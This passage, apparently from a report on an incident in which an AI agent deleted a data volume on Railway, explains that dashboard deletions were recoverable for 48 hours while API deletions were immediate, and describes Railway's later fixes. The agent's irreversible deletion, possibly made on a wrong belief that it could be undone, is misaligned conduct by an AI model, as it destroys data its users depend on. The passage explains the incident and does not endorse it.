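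Whether the deletion was reversible also depended on how it was made. Someone who deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. An agent that had learned about deletions from the dashboard could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the API call was reversible too. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.
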